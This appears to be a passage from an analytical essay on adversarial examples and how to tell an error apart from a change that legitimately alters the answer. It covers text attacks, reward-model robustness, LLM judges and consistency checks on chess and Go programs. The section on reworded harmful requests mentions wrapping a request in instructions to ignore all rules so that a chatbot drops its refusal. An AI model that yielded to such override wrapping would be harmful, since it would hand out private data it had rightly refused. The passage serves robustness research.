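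Morris measured how easily this happens by attacking the similarity models. One program swapped words for synonyms to fool a classifier, with S as the validity check. A second swapped at least three words for antonyms and counted how often S still accepted the result. Morris varied ε, plotted the two success rates against each other and used the area under the curve as a score, scaled so that a useless check gets 0. A good check scores higher because, as ε is loosened, it accepts many of the synonym swaps before it accepts the antonym swaps.

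He tested two similarity models on 100 examples from each of three datasets, with three classifiers per dataset. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which was designed to evaluate generated text, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. It scored lower in all nine comparisons, though it had done better in earlier tests on paraphrases.

At any given limit, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real errors by the classifier. That doesn't follow directly, because the two rates come from different programs, and a synonym attack can also change the meaning by accident. Human checks, such as those by Dyrmishi and colleagues, are better evidence of how often that happens.

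The antonym attack also tests for changed meaning rather than a changed judgement. In one example, it altered a review predicting that "young science fiction fans will stomp away in disgust", replacing "young" with "old" and making two other swaps earlier in the sentence. The meaning is clearly different, but the fans still leave in disgust and the review is still negative. For a sentiment classifier this is a nuisance change, and there was no harm in the similarity model accepting it.

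### Edits that are meant to change the label

A tester can also make a small edit that should change the answer. If "a gripping film" becomes "a tedious film", a classifier that still outputs "positive" has failed. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, treat such tests as a complement to rewordings that keep the meaning, and trace them to a separate line of work by Kaushik and colleagues, among others.

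*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) studies both kinds of failure together. It calls a valid adversarial example "fickle" and an invariance adversarial example "obstinate", and defines both using an oracle. In one obstinate example, a model correctly marks two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems as duplicates. When "difference" is changed to "sameness" in one of them, the model still answers "duplicate", with 97.6% confidence.

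Such examples are easier to make automatically for text than for images, because dictionaries list antonyms. Chen and colleagues allowed their synonym attack to change any number of words but limited the antonym attack to one, since a second antonym might undo the first. They also chose tasks where one antonym usually changes the answer. In one task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows their results for BERT on this task.

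| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

Training with random synonyms gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more likely to overlook antonyms. This resembles Tramèr and colleagues' finding that networks trained to withstand small perturbations misread redrawn digits. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since A2T (second row) reduced the success rate of synonym attacks by 15 points without making antonym attacks more successful.

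The balanced method trains on both kinds of edit. It adds a penalty based on distances between the model's internal representations of the texts:

penalty = α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

The first term pulls the version with synonyms towards the original. The second pushes the version with an antonym away from the original until they are at least m apart. The weights of the two terms are α and β. Antonym attacks then succeeded much less often, though the model lost some of the protection against synonyms that SAFER provides.

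The last column is valid only if each antonym changes the right answer, and Chen and colleagues give a case where it doesn't. Replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" leaves a sentence that still implies "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the test would count the swap as a successful attack. The balanced method may also have taught the model to react to antonyms whether or not they change the right answer, because it uses the same kind of swap in training as in the test.

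### When the output is not a class

A chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so a changed output is no sign of an error. One can extend the criterion by letting O(x) be the set of answers that the oracle would accept for x. An alteration is then a qualitative change if it changes this set, and a valid adversarial example is one where

O(x') = O(x), f(x) is in the set and f(x') is not.

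A judge can say whether two requests are for the same thing, even though nobody can list every acceptable answer. If they are, the same answers are acceptable for both.

*Adversarial Gain* describes attackers who ignored this criterion when they tried to make a translation program output the German words for "dog sits". They succeeded by changing "A toddler is cooking with another person" to a sentence about a dog sitting. But the new output was a fair translation of the new input, so the program had worked as it should.

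For cases with no oracle at hand, *Adversarial Gain* proposes comparing the change in the output with the change in the input:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x')) / D_in(x, x')

D_in and D_out are distances, which for text might come from embeddings. A high gain means that a small edit produced a large change in the output. To decide how high is suspicious, the tester computes the same ratio for random pairs of real texts. In an experiment with a program that summarises news, the gain averaged about 2.2 for these pairs and 135 for attacked texts.

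Some changes in output that a simpler test would count as failures may not count as failures under this measure. In one example, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a sentence praising an actor's work, and a classifier's output changed from positive to negative. The gain was 1.3, not far above the average of 0.85 for real texts in that experiment, because the added words had also changed the sentence's meaning. In another example, two summaries had no words in common. The attack's designers would have counted this as a success, but the second summary was arguably still correct.

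However, gain cannot replace the oracle's judgement. Adding "not" to a long review is a small change that should have a large effect on the output, so a correct classifier will have a high gain. A model whose answer wrongly stays the same has a gain of zero, the best possible score. The distance in the denominator can also be wrong. In one case, an attack added two words to a sentence but the embedding did not change, so the gain was infinite. Gain could still be used to pick out the pairs that people should check first.

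### Rewordings that should leave a ranking unchanged

Some systems output a score, such as a reward model, which rates the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use the reward model to train language models to produce responses that score highly. If its scores depend on irrelevant details, the trained model may learn to exploit them.

Each item in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, reWordBench, has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Ideally, a reworded response would keep its score, but the researchers concede that this is hard to guarantee. For example, putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning, but a judge could reasonably deduct something for style. They therefore test whether the better response still ranks above the worse one. If both responses are put in quotation marks, the style deduction applies equally to both, so their ranking should stay the same.

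Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy when 28 transformations were applied to an existing benchmark. In the benchmark's mathematics items, the better answer always appeared in a box and the worse one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

But some of the transformations can change which response is better. One transformation deletes a random word from each response. For a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, the better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. If the transformation deletes "shark", the better response no longer answers the question. Wu and colleagues discard deletions that lower the sentence similarity below 0.7, but Morris and colleagues had to require at least 0.98 on the same kind of score before readers agreed that the meaning was preserved. Wu and colleagues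 acknowledge that such naturalistic changes may not preserve meaning perfectly, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the caution when it reuses the benchmark.

Another transformation adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one. The programs work as before, but the comments affect the two responses differently, so the argument about equal loss of style does not apply. A variant that adds "# bad" to both is a fairer test.

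As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

| Type of item | Standard model: original, then transformed | Paraphrase-trained model: original, then transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The training reduced the loss of accuracy in every row. In the safety row, however, the new model is less accurate than the standard one even on the transformed items, and its loss is smaller only because it started from a lower accuracy.

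### Language models as judges of sameness

People can't check every rewording, so testers increasingly use a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a model's judgements with those of two people on 150 attacked examples. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

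By this measure, the judge was about as good as a second person. But two people following the same written rules disagreed fairly often about whether two prompts were equivalent, so a single verdict from the judge or a person is weak evidence about a particular pair. Agreement between people was higher, with a kappa of 0.79, on whether an answer contained invented claims.

Judging sameness gets harder with more than two texts. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model and two human experts graded sets of five answers by how closely the answers agreed in meaning. The model's grade matched the experts' exactly in 66% of cases and was within one point in 91%. This level of agreement may be good enough for comparing averages, but not for deciding whether a particular answer has changed.

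Language models can also assign the task's labels directly. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model matched human labels for hate speech on 86.4% of one set of texts and 87.6% of another. The paper accepts some errors in exchange for many more labels. An error rate of 12–14% is large for validity checks, because the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied changed readers' answers by only about 17 points. The errors may also be biased in one direction. For texts from one of the language models in the Hatebench study, most of the mismatches were harmless texts that the labelling model marked as hateful.

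A drop in a judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without human labels. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check film reviews after five different attacks. GPT-4o was right about 91.5% of the original reviews but scored between 61% and 66% on the attacked ones, which seems to be the share it still labelled as before. Either the attacks changed the sentiment of many reviews, or they fooled GPT-4o as well as the model under attack. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human annotators on a given task, which is better than choosing an acceptable level of agreement by eye. For a validity check, the sample used in this test should consist of attacked texts.

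### Reworded harmful requests

Preserving meaning also matters in tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Testers reword a request that the chatbot has refused and count the rewording as a success if the chatbot then answers. The answer is an error only if the chatbot should also have refused the new request.

One of Wu and colleagues' safety items asks for the passport number of the user's roofer. If someone surrounds this question with instructions to ignore all rules, the request is the same and the chatbot should still refuse. But if a rewording turns it into a question about how many digits a passport number has, the chatbot can answer without harm. Added context can also change the right response without changing the request, for example by establishing that the person asking is entitled to the information.

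Paraphrasing lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.8 points on the safety items, compared with 5 to 7 points on the other kinds. The model may be especially sensitive to wording in this area, or the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have softened some of the requests or responses, in which case the original ranking no longer held. Paraphrase training reduced the drop to 3.9 points, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because that training rewards similar scores whether or not the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. People would have to read the paraphrases to check whether the meaning had changed.

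A tester also needs a judgement on the chatbot's reply. A chatbot may respond to a request that is still harmful with text that is vague, wrong or off topic. It has then failed to refuse, but it hasn't supplied what was requested. Testers who report a single success rate should therefore state whether they checked the request, the reply or both.

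## The argument for the criterion and the objections to it

The argument for sorting alterations by the oracle's judgement has four steps:

1. The oracle's judgement of an input fixes the correct output for that input.
2. If an alteration leaves the judgement unchanged, it leaves the correct output unchanged too.
3. A model that was right about the starting input and now gives a different output is therefore wrong.
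4. If the judgement has changed, a changed output is no evidence of error.

If f(x) = O(x) and O(x) = O(x'), then f(x') ≠ f(x) implies f(x') ≠ O(x'). A critic has to show that one of the four steps is false, or that the criterion is useless or unnecessary even if all of them are true.

### When the oracle is wrong

If the oracle is a panel of people, step 1 looks false, because people make mistakes. Goodfellow accepts that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth about a photograph, but he denies that their perception defines the truth. Ideally, he says, a model would be harder to fool than a person. Gilmer and colleagues list things that deceive people, including camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors.

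*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* makes the same point with prime numbers. Suppose someone changes 89 to 91, and a hurried panel calls both numbers prime. Because the panel's judgement hasn't changed, a model that switches from "prime" to "not prime" seems to have made an error, even though it is right, since 91 is 7 × 13. If "correct" just meant "what people say", the panel would be right about 91 too.

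The usual reply is to idealise the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues define theirs as a function that gives every input its true label, and they describe their panel as a way to "simulate" it. Wang and colleagues stipulate that an oracle is free of noise. Step 1 is then true by definition, but nobody can consult such an oracle. Testers can consult only a panel, whose answers are evidence of O(x) but can be wrong.

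The criterion tolerates some of the panel's mistakes, because it only needs the panel to be right about whether the answer has changed. Goodfellow mentions the dhole, a wild dog with its own ImageNet class, as an animal that people are not very good at recognising. If a panel calls both a photograph of a dhole and its altered version a fox, both labels are wrong, but the verdict that the answer hasn't changed can still be right. In that case, if the dataset's label is correctly "dhole", a model that changed its answer from "dhole" to "jackal" has made an error. The verdict is wrong when the panel misses a real change, as it did with 91, or sees a change that isn't there.

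Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether a model might be responding to something real that people can't see. He relies on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks could then classify ordinary photographs well. When the researchers removed the patterns that make networks vulnerable, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The patterns therefore carry real information about what a picture shows, though people can't perceive them. A network that calls the perturbed panda a gibbon may be responding to a real sign of gibbons.

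But a genuine sign can still mislead. If a faint pattern usually accompanies gibbons, and someone adds it to a photograph of a panda, the photograph still contains no gibbon. The network has learned a rule that works well for unaltered pictures and applied it to one where it fails. Buckner also warns that some of these patterns may be artefacts, like lens flare, which can help with prediction without being properties of the thing photographed. He thinks researchers need a theory to distinguish artefacts from real properties.

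The force of the objection depends on what makes an answer correct in a given task. Whether 91 is prime is a matter of arithmetic, and whether a photograph shows a panda depends on what was in front of the camera, so people can be wrong about both. A handwritten digit, however, is a conventional sign, and it is a 5 largely because competent readers take it for one. An attentive panel is therefore close to the ideal oracle for the redrawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues. It is less clear what makes an answer correct for a digitally altered photograph. Elsayed's team note that a perturbed image probably no longer matches any real scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to say what its true class is.

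### Answers that nobody can give

Models now outperform people at some tasks, and a panel cannot supply the right answers for those. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test that doesn't need them. It uses rules of the following form:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the inputs, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for their correct answers.

People must be able to check P and Q, but they don't need to know the answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong. The oracle's unchanged judgement is a special case in which P states that two inputs are equivalent and Q states that their correct answers are equal.

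Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). Nobody can say what the right rating is for most positions, but a novice can see that turning the board should not change the rating when there are no pawns and neither king can castle.

| Change to the position | Why the rating should stay the same | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
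|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or flip a board without pawns or castling | The remaining pieces move alike in every direction | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | The best move doesn't change the expected result | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' situations | Each player inherits the other's prospects | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

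The failures are rare but serious. In about 180 of the 200,000 rotated boards, the two ratings differed by more than a quarter of the scale. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. A deliberate search for inconsistent boards found up to nine times as many of the large failures as random sampling.

Without an answer key, nobody can check step 3's assumption that the model was right about the starting input. These results show that the tester can still prove that the program has made an error, but can't prove which of the two ratings is wrong.

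In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) could often identify the error too. They altered positions in Go, a board game that programs also play better than people, by adding one or two "meaningless" stones that don't affect who will win, such as a stone deep inside territory that one player already controls. They used a stronger setting of a Go program, the "examiner", to confirm that the chances of winning had hardly changed, and human players can usually see that such a stone is pointless. The researchers then looked for positions in which the program under test replied with a plainly bad move.

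Adding two stones to the board could make KataGo, a leading Go program, choose a losing move in 58% of the games taken from one collection. KataGo was limited to 50 simulated lines of play per move, and longer searches generally made the attack harder. Amateur players agreed that the move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked. The amateurs could not have played as well as KataGo, but they could tell that the position had not really changed and that the new move was bad.

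The examiner is a weak point because the added stones might fool it too. Lan and colleagues therefore made it consider, in the altered position, the move it had rated best in the original. This precaution is sensible, but the amateurs didn't confirm 10% of the examples, so the examiner is not an ideal oracle.

Such checks can find errors but cannot rule them out, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. In two studies from 2026, models often gave consistent answers that were wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of recent models on four sets of financial questions and measured how consistently they answered when the questions varied. Of the incorrect answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four models eye charts on which every symbol pointed the same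 way. In their faster mode, the models read every symbol on a chart as pointing the same way in 96% to 100% of trials, but the direction was often wrong, so a check of consistency alone would have passed even the least accurate model.

Someone who looks only for changed outputs will miss errors of this kind. If a model gives the same wrong answer before and after a nuisance change, step 3 never applies.

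### Labels that are too coarse

Step 2 follows from step 1 as long as the oracle and the model answer the same question. Suppose a radiologist says that a scan shows a tumour. Someone then alters the scan so that the tumour appears to have spread, and the radiologist still says "tumour". This is a nuisance change for a model that outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour", but if the model outputs the stage of the disease, the right answer has changed and a new output may be correct. A tester who had asked the radiologist only whether there was a tumour would count the new output as an error.

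The dependence runs in one direction. If a coarse answer can be worked out from a fine one, as "tumour" can from "stage 2 tumour", then

O_fine(x') = O_fine(x) implies O_coarse(x') = O_coarse(x),

but the reverse doesn't hold. Merging classes can therefore turn a qualitative change into a nuisance change, but it can never do the opposite. A tester who has established that the stage is the same needn't ask again whether there is still a tumour. A tester who has only asked about the tumour knows nothing about the stage.

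Researchers often have to merge classes because their judges don't know the finer ones. Elsayed's team expected that typical participants would not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they combined the breeds into "dog". An alteration that turned one breed into another would be a qualitative change under the full list of classes but a nuisance change under theirs. They also combined the networks' probabilities into the same coarse classes, so that people and networks answered the same question.

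The objection therefore does not refute step 2, but it shows that an alteration is qualitative only with respect to a given question. Wang and colleagues account for this in their definition by making every oracle specific to a task. The chosen task can still be unhelpful. If doctors use a tumour detector's score to decide who needs treatment first, a test with only two labels could find no errors even though the detector puts patients in the wrong order.

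### What a changed output shows

Step 3 also needs there to be only one correct output. In Go, several moves can be equally good, so a program that switches from one to another hasn't necessarily made a mistake. One remedy, as with chatbots, is to let O(x) be the set of acceptable answers. Lan and colleagues use a numerical version. They count the new move as wrong only if it costs the player enough:

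|Q(s', a') − V(s')| ≥ η

Here s' is the altered position and a' is the program's move in it. V(s') is the examiner's estimate of the player's chance of winning before the move, Q(s', a') is the estimate after it, and η is a threshold. The program's move in the original position must barely lower the estimated chance of winning, which corresponds to the condition that the model was right about the starting input.

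Step 4 understates the case in one respect. If the model was right at first and the judgement has changed to another class, an unchanged output is certainly wrong, so a changed output makes it more likely that the model is right. Suppose a model reads 100 digits correctly, and someone redraws each as a different digit. The model keeps its old answer for 40, gives the correct new answer for 50 and gives some third answer for 10. It misreads 50 of the 100 redrawn digits, but only 10 of the 60 (17%) for which it changed its output. To catch those 10 errors, a tester still has to compare the new output with the new judgement.

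Step 4 also goes too far because a tester sometimes knows which way the right answer must move. Fluri and colleagues asked language models to forecast quantities such as the men's 100-metre world record in different years. The correct answers for 2032 and 2036 may well differ, but a record time can only fall. If a model forecasts 9.50 seconds for 2032 and 9.55 for 2036, the change in output shows that at least one forecast is wrong. On 50 questions of this kind, GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, put its forecasts badly out of order 16% of the time. A changed output is therefore not evidence of error by itself, but it can be when combined with a rule about the direction of change.

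### From 3 to 5 in 255 steps

Tramèr and colleagues redrew a 3 as a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Suppose each of those pixels goes fully from blank to ink or back, and someone spreads the change over 255 equal steps. Each step then alters each of the 20 pixels by 1/255, or about 0.004, the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. Nobody could see the difference between one image and the next. People asked whether the digit had changed between neighbouring images would say "no" all 255 times, even though the first image is a 3 and the last is a 5.

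This objection is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. It would refute a criterion that relied on comparing neighbouring images side by side, but the oracle answers "Which digit is this?" for each image separately. Its answer must therefore change somewhere along the chain, even though nobody can see at which step.

The result is consistent but odd, because the most-votes rule counts one invisible step as a qualitative change and its equally invisible neighbours as nuisance changes. The rule can also distort scores. If the images are numbered from 0 to 255, the majority of readers might switch from "3" to "5" after image 127 and the model after image 120. These points are almost the same, but a tester who alters image 115 into image 125 will report a valid adversarial example, because the model's output has changed and the majority's answer hasn't.

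Wang and colleagues' assumption that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere doesn't exclude such cases. Under this assumption, almost every input has a safe distance within which the judgement stays the same, but that distance varies. If numbers below 5 are "low" and the rest are "high", 4.9 has a safe distance of 0.1 and 4.99 has one of 0.01. No single limit δ is small enough for every input, and an attacker can look for inputs where δ is too large.

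Graded judgements do better. Instead of the winning label, the tester records the share of readers who choose each class, and measures an alteration by

D(x, x') = ½ · Σₖ |pₖ(x') − pₖ(x)|

where pₖ(x) is the share of readers who assign x to class k. D is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if nobody would give both images the same label. If the share of readers who see a 5 rises evenly along the chain, each step has a D of about 0.004, and the whole chain has a D of 1. No single step has to carry the whole change. In reality the share would probably rise mostly in the middle, but it would still be spread over many steps.

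Whether the model is right also becomes a matter of degree. The model labels image 125 a "5", and about 49% of readers see a 5 too. It makes little sense to score that answer the same as a "5" for an image that everyone reads as a 3.

Grading by vote share requires many readers to detect small changes. The alteration from image 115 to image 125 moves the shares by about 4 percentage points. By ordinary statistical standards, a tester would need some 2,600 readers for each image to have a good chance of detecting that shift, but the panels in most studies have ten people or fewer. Anyone who needs a pass or a fail must also still choose a cut-off, which brings back a sharp line. This hardly matters for most test images. The speckled 3, for example, is far from the middle of the chain and gets the same verdict under any reasonable cut-off.

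### If there is an oracle, why build a model?

Wang and colleagues raise the objection to their own approach that a classifier seems unnecessary if one can easily reproduce the oracle. They answer that classifiers are faster and use less computing power. Their example is the virtual machine that checks PDF files, which identifies malicious files well but is slow and takes a lot of computing power. A company can run the virtual machine on a few thousand files to test a detector, then use the detector on every incoming attachment.

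At the wages that Reznik and colleagues paid, ten human votes on each of 1,000 altered pictures would cost about $250. For a service that labels a million pictures a day, ten votes on each would cost about $250,000 a day, and users would have to wait for the answers.

The objection has more force when the oracle is another model. If a tester trusts an automatic judge to correct the classifier, and the judge costs no more to run, the tester would do better to use the judge instead of the classifier. A tester who relies on such a judge should therefore be able to say what advantage the classifier has, such as speed or the ability to run on a phone.

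It fails for tasks like chess. A novice who can see that two boards are equivalent knows enough to catch the program in an error, but not nearly enough to replace it.

### Errors without a starting input

A last objection is that the criterion requires an altered version of an existing input, which real attackers don't need. Gilmer and colleagues show an advertisement that a spammer made from scratch, as a picture, to get past a filter. They also find it implausible that the makers of malicious software would limit themselves to modifying a randomly chosen program. Goodfellow gives a harmless example of his own, a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading model described it only as "material". His family weren't certain what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for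 a setting that would fool the model.

The condition f(x') ≠ O(x') is enough to show that the model is wrong in such cases. Tramèr and colleagues call this the broadest definition and say it has proven difficult to work with because it depends on the oracle. But that is no reason to prefer the pairwise criterion, which requires the oracle's judgement of both x and x'.

Goodfellow explains that testers reuse the starting image's label only because people are too slow and expensive to label every attacked image. He would rather test models on every possible input if there were a way to label them. On this view, the starting input is a stand-in for the oracle, so a tester who asks the oracle about the altered input no longer needs the starting input. The objection is right that proving an error doesn't require a pair of inputs, except where it is easier to judge whether two inputs have the same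 answer than to judge the answer itself, as in chess.

Explaining a model's error requires comparing two inputs that differ in a known way. The comparison shows what the output depends on, whereas a wrong answer to a single input gives no hint of its cause. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces this kind of explanation to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. A pair of inputs tests this directly. If a model classifies a clean 0 correctly but classifies the same 0 with a few dots around it as a 5, the dots caused the error.

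Freiesleben imagines a postal service that must pay €5 for each letter its digit reader sends to the wrong address. One search turns up pairs in which a line at the lower left makes the difference between a 5 and a 6, and the reader's output changes with it. Another turns up the 0 with dots. Both searches minimise the same quantity,

d(x, x') + λ · d'(f(x'), y)

where y is the output the searcher wants, d and d' are distances, and λ sets how much weight the output gets. Each pair reveals something that the reader relies on. Whether it is right to do so depends on the true label, which changes with the line and not with the dots. The postal service can leave the first habit alone and must train the reader out of the second.

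The cause of an error matters because the remedies can work against each other. Training a model to ignore small changes can make it overlook real ones, as happened with the redrawn digits and with antonyms. A developer can't tell which training to use from an error count that doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

A pair can also reveal a cause that no ordinary test would. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a reversible network to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 10, in 100 dimensions. It reached 100% accuracy, so there were no errors to study, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. A second classifier, which used only the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this weakness in the region they examined. The first network had preserved the information it needed but was not using it, so more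 training data of the same kind would not have been the obvious fix.

The diagnosis depends on the choice of starting input, because the same error can look like oversensitivity when compared with one input and insensitivity when compared with another. If an input was made from scratch, the tester has to supply the comparison afterwards. Goodfellow did this with the apple by blurring the photograph. The model correctly labelled the blurred version "still life photography", and he concluded that the model could classify such a picture correctly but that the mesh bag had caused the original error.
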